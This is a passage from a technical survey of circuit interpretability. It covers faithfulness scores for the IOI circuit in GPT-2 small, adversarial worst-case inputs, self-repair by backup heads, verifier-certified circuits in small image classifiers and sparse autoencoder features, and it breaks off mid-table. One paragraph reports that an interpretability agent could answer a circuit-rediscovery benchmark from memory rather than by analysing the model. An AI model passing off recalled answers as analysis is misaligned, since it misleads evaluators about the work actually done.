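If $K$ is the whole circuit, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, but the rest of the model still answers correctly. There are too many sets $K$ to test them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mostly mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

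The researchers also tested minimality, which asks whether each head matters once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the normal logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore have left out the backup heads.

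### The score changes with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that much of the 87 per cent depends on how the test was set up, including the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.0 out of 2.05, or 98 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average about 538. The original score used the first method. When Miller and colleagues used the second, the IOI score was substantially higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

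| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the subject first | Higher |

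The version that best matches the original hypothesis ablates connections at specific token positions, and its median score was well over 100 per cent. This means the circuit separates the two names more strongly when the rest of the model is held at its average. The information that this ablation removes must normally reduce the logit difference, and a contract has to bound this kind of outside influence.

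Scores also vary between prompts under a single method. In the original kind of test, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where it scores too high offset those where it scores too low.

Zero ablation and mean ablation test different claims. Zero ablation removes everything a component supplies, including information that is the same in every prompt, so the circuit has to contain whatever makes the model expect a name. Mean ablation keeps that information, so it tests only which name the model chooses. For the same reason, the universal formula that Hadad and colleagues certify for image classifiers specifies the frozen values $\alpha$. A certificate for one choice of $\alpha$ implies nothing about another, and the network does not use either choice when it runs normally.

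*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) identifies another problem with using this circuit as a benchmark. An AI agent asked to rediscover the circuit could answer from memory without analysing the model. The paper reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the "canonical heads reported for GPT-2-small". The answer also wrongly describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit, when they act on the name movers' attention. A contract based on this description would specify the wrong output variable.

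### Searching for the worst prompts

An average score doesn't show how badly the circuit fails on its worst input. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the worst inputs to three published circuits. Besides IOI, they tested a greater-than circuit, which completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and a docstring circuit, which names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

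They replaced the value of each connection outside a circuit with its value on a second, corrupted prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for the next word, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of $D$ would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of $e^{-D}$, which is 55 per cent for $D = 0.59$ and about 0.015 per cent for $D = 8.83$.

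In the matched tests, the corrupted prompt kept details of the original, such as the place and the object. In the mixed tests, any original prompt could be paired with any corrupted prompt from the same task. Each row covers a million pairs.

| Circuit and test | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI, mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
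| Docstring, matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring, mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than, mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In one of the IOI prompts where the circuit matches the full model worst, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with a logit more than 6 above its next choice. The prompt is an ordinary one from the original templates.

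The mixed test changes the place and the object as well as the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso justify this by pointing out that the published explanation of IOI doesn't use the place or the object. If that explanation were complete, changing them outside the circuit should do little harm, but the mean divergence rises almost ninefold. Part of the rise probably comes from the measure, which includes every possible next word. In several of the worst cases the circuit predicts "them", a natural ending for a corrupted prompt in which a third person gives something to two others.

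The IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts with romantic objects such as "kiss" and "necklace". The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active on these prompts. Their dataset had only eight objects, so other objects may cause worse failures. The greater-than circuit was much more robust. Even on its ten worst prompts, its most likely answer agreed with the model's in the mixed test and was a permitted year in the matched test.

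They also prove how many random samples it takes to bound a percentile. With 1,049 independent samples, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident of an upper bound on the 99th percentile. No such result is available for the maximum.

GPT-2 small can be run on every prompt in the IOI input set. With 30 templates (counting both name orders), 9,900 ordered pairs of names and at most 400 combinations of place and object, there are at most about 119 million prompts. Running them all would establish a universal claim about the model's behavior on this set without any circuit. A circuit-based proof would be more useful if it covered a larger set, such as sentences outside the templates.

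The model's own algorithm can fail on a larger set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to design prompts that mention both names twice. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model predicted the subject over the indirect object on 23.4 per cent of these prompts, against 0.7 per cent of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. Any contract for this circuit would need to assume that the indirect object occurs only once, or make a weaker guarantee.

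### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Several other heads had started to write the correct name more strongly, and head 10.7, a negative name mover, had switched to raising the correct logit. The researchers chose the eight strongest newly active heads, using a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of these behave much like the original name movers, while the others attend partly or mainly to the subject.

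*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the backup head 10.6. It directly adds 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model, but 0.21 once the main name movers are removed. A search that ranks heads by their effect in the intact model would probably leave it out.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers on the logits changed. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, the method that Wang and colleagues had guessed leads models to learn backups. Dropout randomly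 switches off parts of the network during training.

McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of compensation. Sometimes a later attention layer adds more of the missing answer, and sometimes late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely word lower it less. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no backup has replaced the head.

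Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of models of several sizes and families, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct logit rose after the ablation.

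They also found a cause that involves no response from any head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

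Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head's effect of 0.5 disappears and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so the 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

LayerNorm made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, with values for single tokens limited to between 0 and 100 per cent. Elsewhere, Rushing and Nanda give about 30 per cent as LayerNorm's share of the self-repair itself, and they advise treating the figure as rough. Much of the rest comes from a few neurons that lower the logit less after the ablation, as in the MLP example. These neurons differ between prompts, and for one head in a smaller Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

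Newer studies question whether "repair" is the right word. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that components already oppose each other in the intact model and that ablation only exposes this. On IOI, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule relating response to intervention size were counterweights, meaning that they push against another component. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads' contribution grew, while the heads that suppress copied words weakened steadily until almost no suppression was left by the tenth removal. But when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. Their response to a full ablation must therefore depend on other routes through the model.

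### What redundancy means for a proof

A proof about the actual weights remains sound if the model has backup heads. For every input in the set, it bounds the total of all contributions to the logits, including those from the backup heads. Their behavior after a knockout doesn't matter because the proof concerns the intact model.

Redundancy can loosen the bound when an engineer proves a separate contract for each part. If the backup heads contribute more whenever the name movers contribute less, adding the two worst cases underestimates their combined contribution. The "mean+diff" trick addresses this problem in the Max-of-4 proofs. The backup heads' contract could refer to the name movers' contribution, but that would add another variable at the boundary. The standing opposition reported in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* suggests that such dependence also exists in intact models, though its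 strength on ordinary inputs is unclear.

Redundancy undermines claims that a part is necessary. The name movers do most of the direct copying in the intact model, yet removing them reduces the logit difference by only 5 per cent. This small drop does not show that they are unimportant. A necessity claim is about a modified network, so it must specify the modification, and evidence from one kind of ablation may not carry over to another.

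Contracts inferred from ablations can be false. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a researcher who sees the logit fall by 0.2 after ablating a head might write a contract that the head contributes 0.2, when it actually contributes 0.5. Adding up several such figures would not give the model's logit. A contract usable in a proof has to come from the weights and a stated set of inputs, and ablation can only suggest what to prove.

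The most serious consequence is for negative claims. Even if an engineer proves that the three name movers never copy a certain name, the model may still output it, because head 10.6 or a head outside the circuit can copy it. Switching off the name movers would not prevent this either. In the earlier example of a model with two circuits, one working circuit is enough to prove that the model answers correctly, but proving that it never gives a certain answer requires checking both. In a transformer, the contributions add up, so even a positive guarantee needs a limit on how far the negative name movers and everything else can lower the correct name's logit. A negative guarantee needs an upper limit on what every route can contribute to the output, including routes nobody has identified. The greedy search for incomplete sets suggests that the 26 heads do not cover all of these routes.

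## Circuits in image classifiers certified by a network verifier

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not rule out failures worse than the ones they sampled, but a network verifier can. In work presented at ICLR 2026, Hadad and colleagues used a verifier called α,β-CROWN to find circuits that stay close to the full network on every input in a stated region.

The four networks are small. One recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) and has 34 neurons in three fully connected layers, with 10,479 parameters. Two are convolutional, one sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) and the other recognising 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a synthetic image of a runway. The layer sizes imply that the largest network has about 270,000 parameters.

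In the digit network, a circuit is a set of neurons. In the other three, it is a set of convolutional filters (pattern detectors applied across the whole image), of which the networks have 72, 48 and 8 respectively. The dense layers at the end of these networks hold most of the weights, but the search cannot remove them.

### Checking a circuit against its network

A circuit $C$ is input-robust if it meets the universal version of faithfulness from the first section, with tolerance $\delta$, on a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of images close to a few test images:

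$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z} = \bigcup_{j} \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_j): \quad \lVert f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

Each $x_j$ is a test image, and $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_j)$ contains every image that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. The experiments use three images of the same class at a time and set everything outside the circuit to zero, so $\alpha = 0$.

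A verifier normally checks a property of one network, but this formula compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a siamese encoding. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. In the copy, they replace every component outside the circuit with constants. The result is one larger network with two sets of logits, and the verifier checks whether any input in $\mathcal{Z}$ makes the two logits for the correct class differ by more than $\delta$.

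Suppose a network has two neurons, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$, and outputs $a + 5b$. The proposed circuit keeps $a$ and sets $b$ to 0. The circuit is exact at $x = 0.5$, but for $x$ between 0.5 and 1 it can be off by as much as 0.5, because $b$ reaches 0.1 at $x = 1$. A verifier would certify the circuit for a tolerance of $\delta = 0.5$ and find a counterexample for $\delta = 0.4$. The error exceeds 0.4 only in the top 4 per cent of the interval, so a test on ten random points would probably miss it.

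To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and works from the last layer to the first. It removes a component if the verifier can prove that what remains stays within the tolerance.

### Every value the rest of the network can take

Setting the rest of the network to zero is arbitrary, as the varying IOI scores showed. The definition of a patching-robust circuit replaces this single choice with a range:

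$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z}): \quad \lVert f_C(x_j \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for each } x_j$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of activations that the components outside the circuit produce when the network runs on inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$. In the two-neuron example, $b$ can take any value from 0 to 0.1. At $x = 0.5$, the circuit's output then lies between 0.5 and 1, so the error is at most 0.5.

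The verifier again receives two networks side by side, but with separate inputs. The circuit's copy runs on the image $x_j$, while the full network runs on a second image $z$, which can be anything in $\mathcal{Z}$. Extra connections carry the activations of components outside the circuit from the full network into the copy.

This test comes closer to a contract than any other circuit test described so far. Module H's contract was false when H actually computed $10 - u + w$ and $w$ had no bound. A patching-robust circuit has such a bound, because the proof covers every value that the rest of the network can supply on the stated set. This meets the second requirement and a weaker form of the third, in which outside influence is bounded rather than absent. The bound can also be tighter than in the Max-of-4 proofs, which often gave each omitted term its own worst value. Here all the outside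 values come from the same image $z$, so the proof can account for components that cancel each other.

The definition still tests the circuit itself on only the three images $x_j$. Hadad and colleagues fix this by certifying both kinds of robustness in one query. The query runs three networks side by side, and the tolerance must hold for every input $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ combined with every outside activation from a set $\mathcal{Z}'$ that contains $\mathcal{Z}$.

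With this double guarantee, an engineer could freeze the outside components at any one reachable value, prove something about the much simpler function that remains, and allow for an error of $\delta$. If the circuit's logit for the correct class never falls below 8 and $\delta$ is 2, the full network's logit for that class never falls below 6. But the main experiments bound only the correct class's logit, so they do not guarantee that the network predicts the right class. For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues also tried a tolerance of 4 on all ten logits. The correct logit could then be 4 lower in the full network than in the circuit, and another class's logit 4 higher. Proving that the network predicts the right class would therefore require a margin of more than 8 in the circuit. Input-robust circuits under this criterion kept 28 of the 34 neurons on average.

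Patching robustness can also hold trivially. If the circuit is empty, every activation comes from $z$, so the output is the network's own output on $z$. The empty circuit therefore passes whenever the network's output changes by at most $\delta$ over the set. In one run with the double guarantee, the search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers left out of their results. Over a very small neighbourhood, a certificate may reflect how little the network's output changes there more than which components produce it.

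### Sampled and certified circuits

The comparison method uses the same algorithm but checks the tolerance only on the three images. The verifier then checks whether the circuit stays within the tolerance over the whole neighbourhood. The table gives averages over 100 groups of images (129 for the traffic signs), and "robust" is the share of groups for which the circuit passed the verifier's check. All certified circuits are robust by construction.

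| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: seconds | Certified: size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

The neighbourhoods are tiny. Each pixel can change by at most 0.001 for the traffic signs and by at most 0.005 to 0.015 for the other networks, but more than half of the sampled circuits still exceeded the tolerance somewhere in these neighbourhoods. Adding a few components was enough to prevent this. For example, the certified circuits for CIFAR-10 have about three more filters on average.

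The sampled method is a weak competitor because it checks only the original three images. A search that also tried random or adversarial points near them might do much better with far less computation than a proof requires, but Hadad and colleagues report no such comparison. The algorithm also tends to remove components until little of the tolerance is left. If a circuit is already off by 1.9 on an image and the tolerance is 2, an input change that adds 0.2 to the error makes it fail. The percentages don't show how far the failed circuits exceeded the tolerance.

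The running time comes from querying the verifier about one component at a time. For CIFAR-10 it works out at about 41 seconds per filter, close to the 45-second search limit for each query, so many queries may have timed out. A query that times out proves nothing, so the algorithm has to keep the component. The circuit may then be larger than necessary, but its certificate is still valid. The researchers also excluded the 1 to 5 per cent of groups for which the check of the sampled circuit timed out.

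For patching robustness, they compared certified circuits with circuits found by zero ablation and mean ablation.

| Network | Zero ablation: size | Zero ablation: robust | Mean ablation: size | Mean ablation: robust | Certified: size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 |
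| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 |

The tolerance for CIFAR-10 was only 0.1 here, and the certified circuits kept 91 per cent of the filters. Timeouts removed 31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 cases and 12 per cent of the MNIST cases from the comparison, so these robustness figures are less certain than those for input robustness.

Larger input sets need larger circuits. For the digit network, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average input-robust circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, while the share of sampled circuits that passed fell from 46 per cent to zero. For TaxiNet, doubling $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.01 enlarged the certified circuit to 7.9 of the 8 filters. Modules are useful when they are much smaller than the system, and in these networks the certified circuits are that small only for small neighbourhoods of a few images.

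The certificates also save no verification work. Each query contains both the full network and a copy of the circuit, so it is a larger problem than proving something about the full network directly, and the search needs one query per component. An engineer would make up for this extra computation only by reusing the same certified circuit in many later proofs. The certificates also leave the boundary variables unlabeled. Hadad and colleagues examine what some filters respond to. In one bird photograph, a filter found only in the certified circuit responds strongly where the adversarial noise is concentrated. They present this as an informal illustration, and no guarantee covers it.

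### When adding a component breaks a circuit

Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. It was not monotonic in the string editor, where merging the repeat circuit into the reverse circuit ruined the reverse circuit's ability to reverse strings.

Zero ablation can break this rule in a network with only three hidden units. Let $v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $v_3 = x$, and let the output be $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, which equals $x$. On inputs between 0 and 1, $v_3$ alone is a perfect circuit. Adding $v_1$ gives $2x$, which is wrong, and adding $v_2$ as well makes the circuit right again. The search algorithm starts with all three units and cannot remove any single one without making the output wrong, so it stops before reaching the circuit that contains only $v_3$.

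Hadad and colleagues prove that the double guarantee is monotonic under a condition they call closure under concatenation. This condition requires that the activations of some components on one input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ and the activations of other components on a different input can be produced together by a single input in $\mathcal{Z}'$. If the condition holds, the simple search always returns a circuit with no smaller faithful circuit inside it.

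They do not test whether real activations meet the condition. Such activations generally can't meet it in a network with several layers. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the value 1 on image A and 3 on image B. Closure would require an input that gives the whole first layer its activations from A and also gives this neuron the value 3. But the first layer determines the second, so its activations from A always give this neuron the value 1. The condition can therefore hold exactly only if the later components do not vary over the set. All four networks have several layers whose components vary with the input.

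The claims about minimal size depend on this condition, but the certificates of robustness don't, because the verifier checks each circuit directly. The researchers derive a lower bound on circuit size from blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The bound is the size of the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set. They tested this on 50 digit images, checking groups of up to three neurons, with as many as 6,579 groups per image. No circuit was smaller than its bound, and some matched it. This fits the theory, but without closure the bound isn't proved for these networks.

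An engineer could get monotonicity by making the guarantee stricter. The proof would allow every component outside the circuit to take any value in its interval, independently of the others, instead of only the activations that occur together. If the intervals contain every value each component can compute from the intervals of earlier ones, adding a component to a certified circuit cannot break the certificate. The proof must then cover combinations of activations that never occur, as with the box of intervals in the first section, and the circuits that pass will be larger.

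Monotonicity would also allow a limited kind of composition. Suppose one circuit is certified for images of stop signs and another for images of speed limit signs, and both certificates cover the same set of outside activations, including those from both classes. Under monotonicity, the union of the two circuits would be certified for both kinds of image without a new check. In the string editor and the speech model, the researchers had to test every merge.

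Hadad and colleagues certify one circuit at a time, for one group of images, and do not merge circuits. The digit experiment therefore produces a hundred separate certificates, ten for each digit, rather than one circuit for each digit. They also do not chain circuits. Each certificate compares final outputs, not the activations that one circuit would pass to the next, so the growth of errors along a chain, the fourth requirement, doesn't arise in their experiments.

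### Several perfect circuits in one network

In the exclusive-or network from the first section, let $v_1$ to $v_6$ be the components that compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. Both $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are perfect circuits for the output $x_2$. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 are perfect circuits, and five of those contain no smaller perfect circuit.

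The example also separates four meanings of "minimal" that papers on circuits often leave vague.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
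| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

Both $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are robust to patching, so patching robustness does not single out one circuit. When $\{v_2, v_4\}$ runs on one input and the other four components take their values from another input $(z_1, z_2)$, those values are $z_2$, $z_1$, $z_1 \oplus z_2$ and 0. They cancel to 0, so the circuit's output is still $x_2$. The same happens for $\{v_1\}$. If each outside component could take its values independently, as in the stricter guarantee, the values would not always cancel. Only $v_6$, which is always 0, could then be left out, so the smallest certified circuit would be unique but would contain the other five components.

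Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. They call an explanation identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one the accepted criteria allow. They trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated every candidate explanation. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly. Many parts of it compute the function on their own, and each part has several consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. An interpretation is consistent if reading a variable off the neurons gives the same value as computing it from earlier variables, much like component equivalence in the 2-SAT study.

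They also worked in the other direction, starting from a known algorithm and searching for it in the network. They changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the algorithm's output with the network's. Two different algorithms each passed this test perfectly in several places in the network.

A proof doesn't need a unique explanation. If two circuits both have sound contracts, an engineer can use whichever gives the better bound. Non-uniqueness causes trouble when people divide the same network differently. A contract about $v_1$ and a contract about $v_2$ and $v_4$ have different boundary variables, so neither contract's guarantee can serve as the other's assumption. Non-uniqueness also weakens negative claims about any one circuit, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept any explanation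 that lets them predict or control the network, and add stricter criteria only where uniqueness is important.

Listing all the alternatives isn't feasible in larger networks. The digit network has about 17 billion possible sets of neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network, with 72 filters, has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible sets of filters. Méloux and colleagues say that enumerating all circuits in complex models is intractable, citing work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. That work also introduced quasi-minimality and a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit. With 72 filters, the search needs at most 7 tests, whereas finding a locally minimal circuit can take more than 2,600. However, a quasi-minimal circuit can be the entire network, as the exclusive-or example shows. These counts also leave out the time each test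 takes, and a single test that requires a proof by a verifier can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Stability under changes to the dataset

A certificate can also cover the method used to find a circuit. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples of some concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a slightly different set can give a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that its result does not depend on a few particular examples.

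Their method works with any algorithm for finding circuits. It creates 1,000 random versions of the dataset, deleting each example with a fixed probability $p$, and runs the algorithm on every version. If a component appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, the method includes it in the final circuit. If the component is absent from more than a fraction $\tau$, the method excludes it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

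The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula follows from the chance, $p^r$, that random deletion removes all $r$ edited examples. When that happens, the edits make no difference, so they can change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which a share of $\tau$ cannot fall below one half. With the settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, one edit can reduce a 95 per cent share to no less than 55 per cent. Two edits could reduce it to 31 per cent, so the guarantee covers only one. Larger datasets allow higher deletion rates, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits. The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence because the method estimates the shares from random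 samples.

They describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged by such edits, but the formula guarantees only that the majority vote on each component stays the same. Suppose an algorithm always includes a component unless one new photograph is in the dataset. After someone adds the photograph, random deletion removes it 60 per cent of the time, so the component still gets 60 per cent of the votes. That is a majority, but less than the 95 per cent the method requires, so a second run would abstain on this component.

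Hadad and colleagues use the verifier to prove that a fixed circuit agrees with the network on a region of inputs. Anani and colleagues instead prove that small changes to the examples would not affect which components are chosen. This stability does not show that the circuit is useful, because a discovery algorithm that always returned the same useless circuit would also be stable.

Their accuracy results show the difference. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, circuits from the 101-layer network ResNet-101 classified 95 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78 per cent for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a harder collection, the figures were 94 and 7 per cent. Each circuit belongs to one class and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues take the gains as evidence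 that certified circuits capture the concept better, and their visualised features partly support this. But the gap on ImageNet-A means that the circuits and the full network give different answers on at least 87 per cent of the images. A proof that used such a circuit in place of the network would be wrong about the network on most of them.

The method scales much further because it doesn't have to prove anything about the network's computation. It runs on ResNet-101 and GPT-2 small and takes about 2.4 times as long as running the underlying algorithm once. On the original IOI prompts, its circuits matched the full model's accuracy with 58 per cent fewer connections than the standard method needed. An engineer could use it to choose a stable candidate circuit and then pass that circuit to a verifier, but Anani and colleagues point out that the second step is limited to small models because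 it relies on exact verifiers.

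## Sparse autoencoder features as the variables of a contract

Hadad and colleagues' verifier proved statements about sets of filters without establishing what the filters represent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide labeled variables. An SAE is a wide network that encodes a model's activations as a few active features, then reconstructs the activations from them. These features look like good boundary variables because few are active at a time, and each has a description and a rule for computing its value. But the reconstruction is only approximate, so a proof stated in terms of features needs a bound on the error.

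### What an SAE and a transcoder compute

An SAE reads one activation vector $h$, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one position. It computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, and an SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 has 24,576 of them. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and the entries of $z$ are their strengths. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the training objective as

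$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ penalises activity in $z$ and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. A TopK SAE can do without the penalty, because it keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

After an SAE is trained, another language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short label for it. These labels are weak evidence of what the feature means. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a finding that labels get similar scores whether the SAE was trained on a trained model or on one with random weights.

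A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe a computation and not just a state, so researchers can trace how earlier features affect later ones through the MLP. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders in an image generator with SAEs that reconstructed the same MLP outputs. In all six settings, the transcoders had about the same error as SAEs with equally many active features, or slightly less.

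### A contract over two features

Suppose a component in layer 7 reads the residual stream along a direction $u$ of length 1, and an engineer wants to limit the reading $y = u \cdot h$. Feature A adds 0.8 to $y$ for each unit of its strength, feature B adds 0.6, and the other features add nothing. The engineer might write this contract:

- For every input in the stated set, if feature A is below 5 and feature B is at most 10 at layer 6, then $y$ is below 10.

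The arithmetic is right, since $0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 10 = 10$. But it applies to $u \cdot \hat{h}$, and the model computes with $h$. Writing $r = h - \hat{h}$ for the reconstruction error, the real reading is

$$y = 0.8\,z_A + 0.6\,z_B + u \cdot r$$

If no coordinate of $r$ exceeds $\delta$ in size, then $|u \cdot r|$ is at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u$. If $u$ is a unit vector spread evenly over 768 coordinates, that sum is $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The contract can then guarantee only that $y$ is below 11.4 when $\delta = 0.05$ and below 37.7 when $\delta = 1$, and without a bound on $r$ it guarantees nothing about the model.

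The average error from training can't replace $\delta$, because the contract covers every input in the set. The error may also contain a feature that the dictionary lacks. Researchers who trace circuits through transcoders often correct for the error by adding the exact difference on the prompt they are studying, but each prompt needs a different correction.

An engineer can avoid $\delta$ by treating "A is below 5" as a condition on $h$, since the encoder computes A's strength directly from $h$. A verifier would then search all activations that meet the condition, without using the decoder. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a similar check. It uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to express concepts in the activations of an image classifier, then uses linear programs to test conditions on those concepts throughout chosen regions.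 Each test takes seconds at most. In a language model, though, the boundary would still include all 768 coordinates of the stream, and the features would only shrink the set of activations to search.

### Paraphrases and the top 20 features

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the active features survive a change of wording. They used SAEs and transcoders for five families of open models, and sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence, they chose a word with many meanings and compared the 20 strongest features at that word before and after an attack. There were three levels of paraphrase:

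- Minor: replace one earlier word with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary.
- Medium: replace every earlier content word with a synonym.
- Major: have a language model rephrase the sentence.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If 10 of the 20 features stay and the other 10 are replaced, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

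| Model and replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
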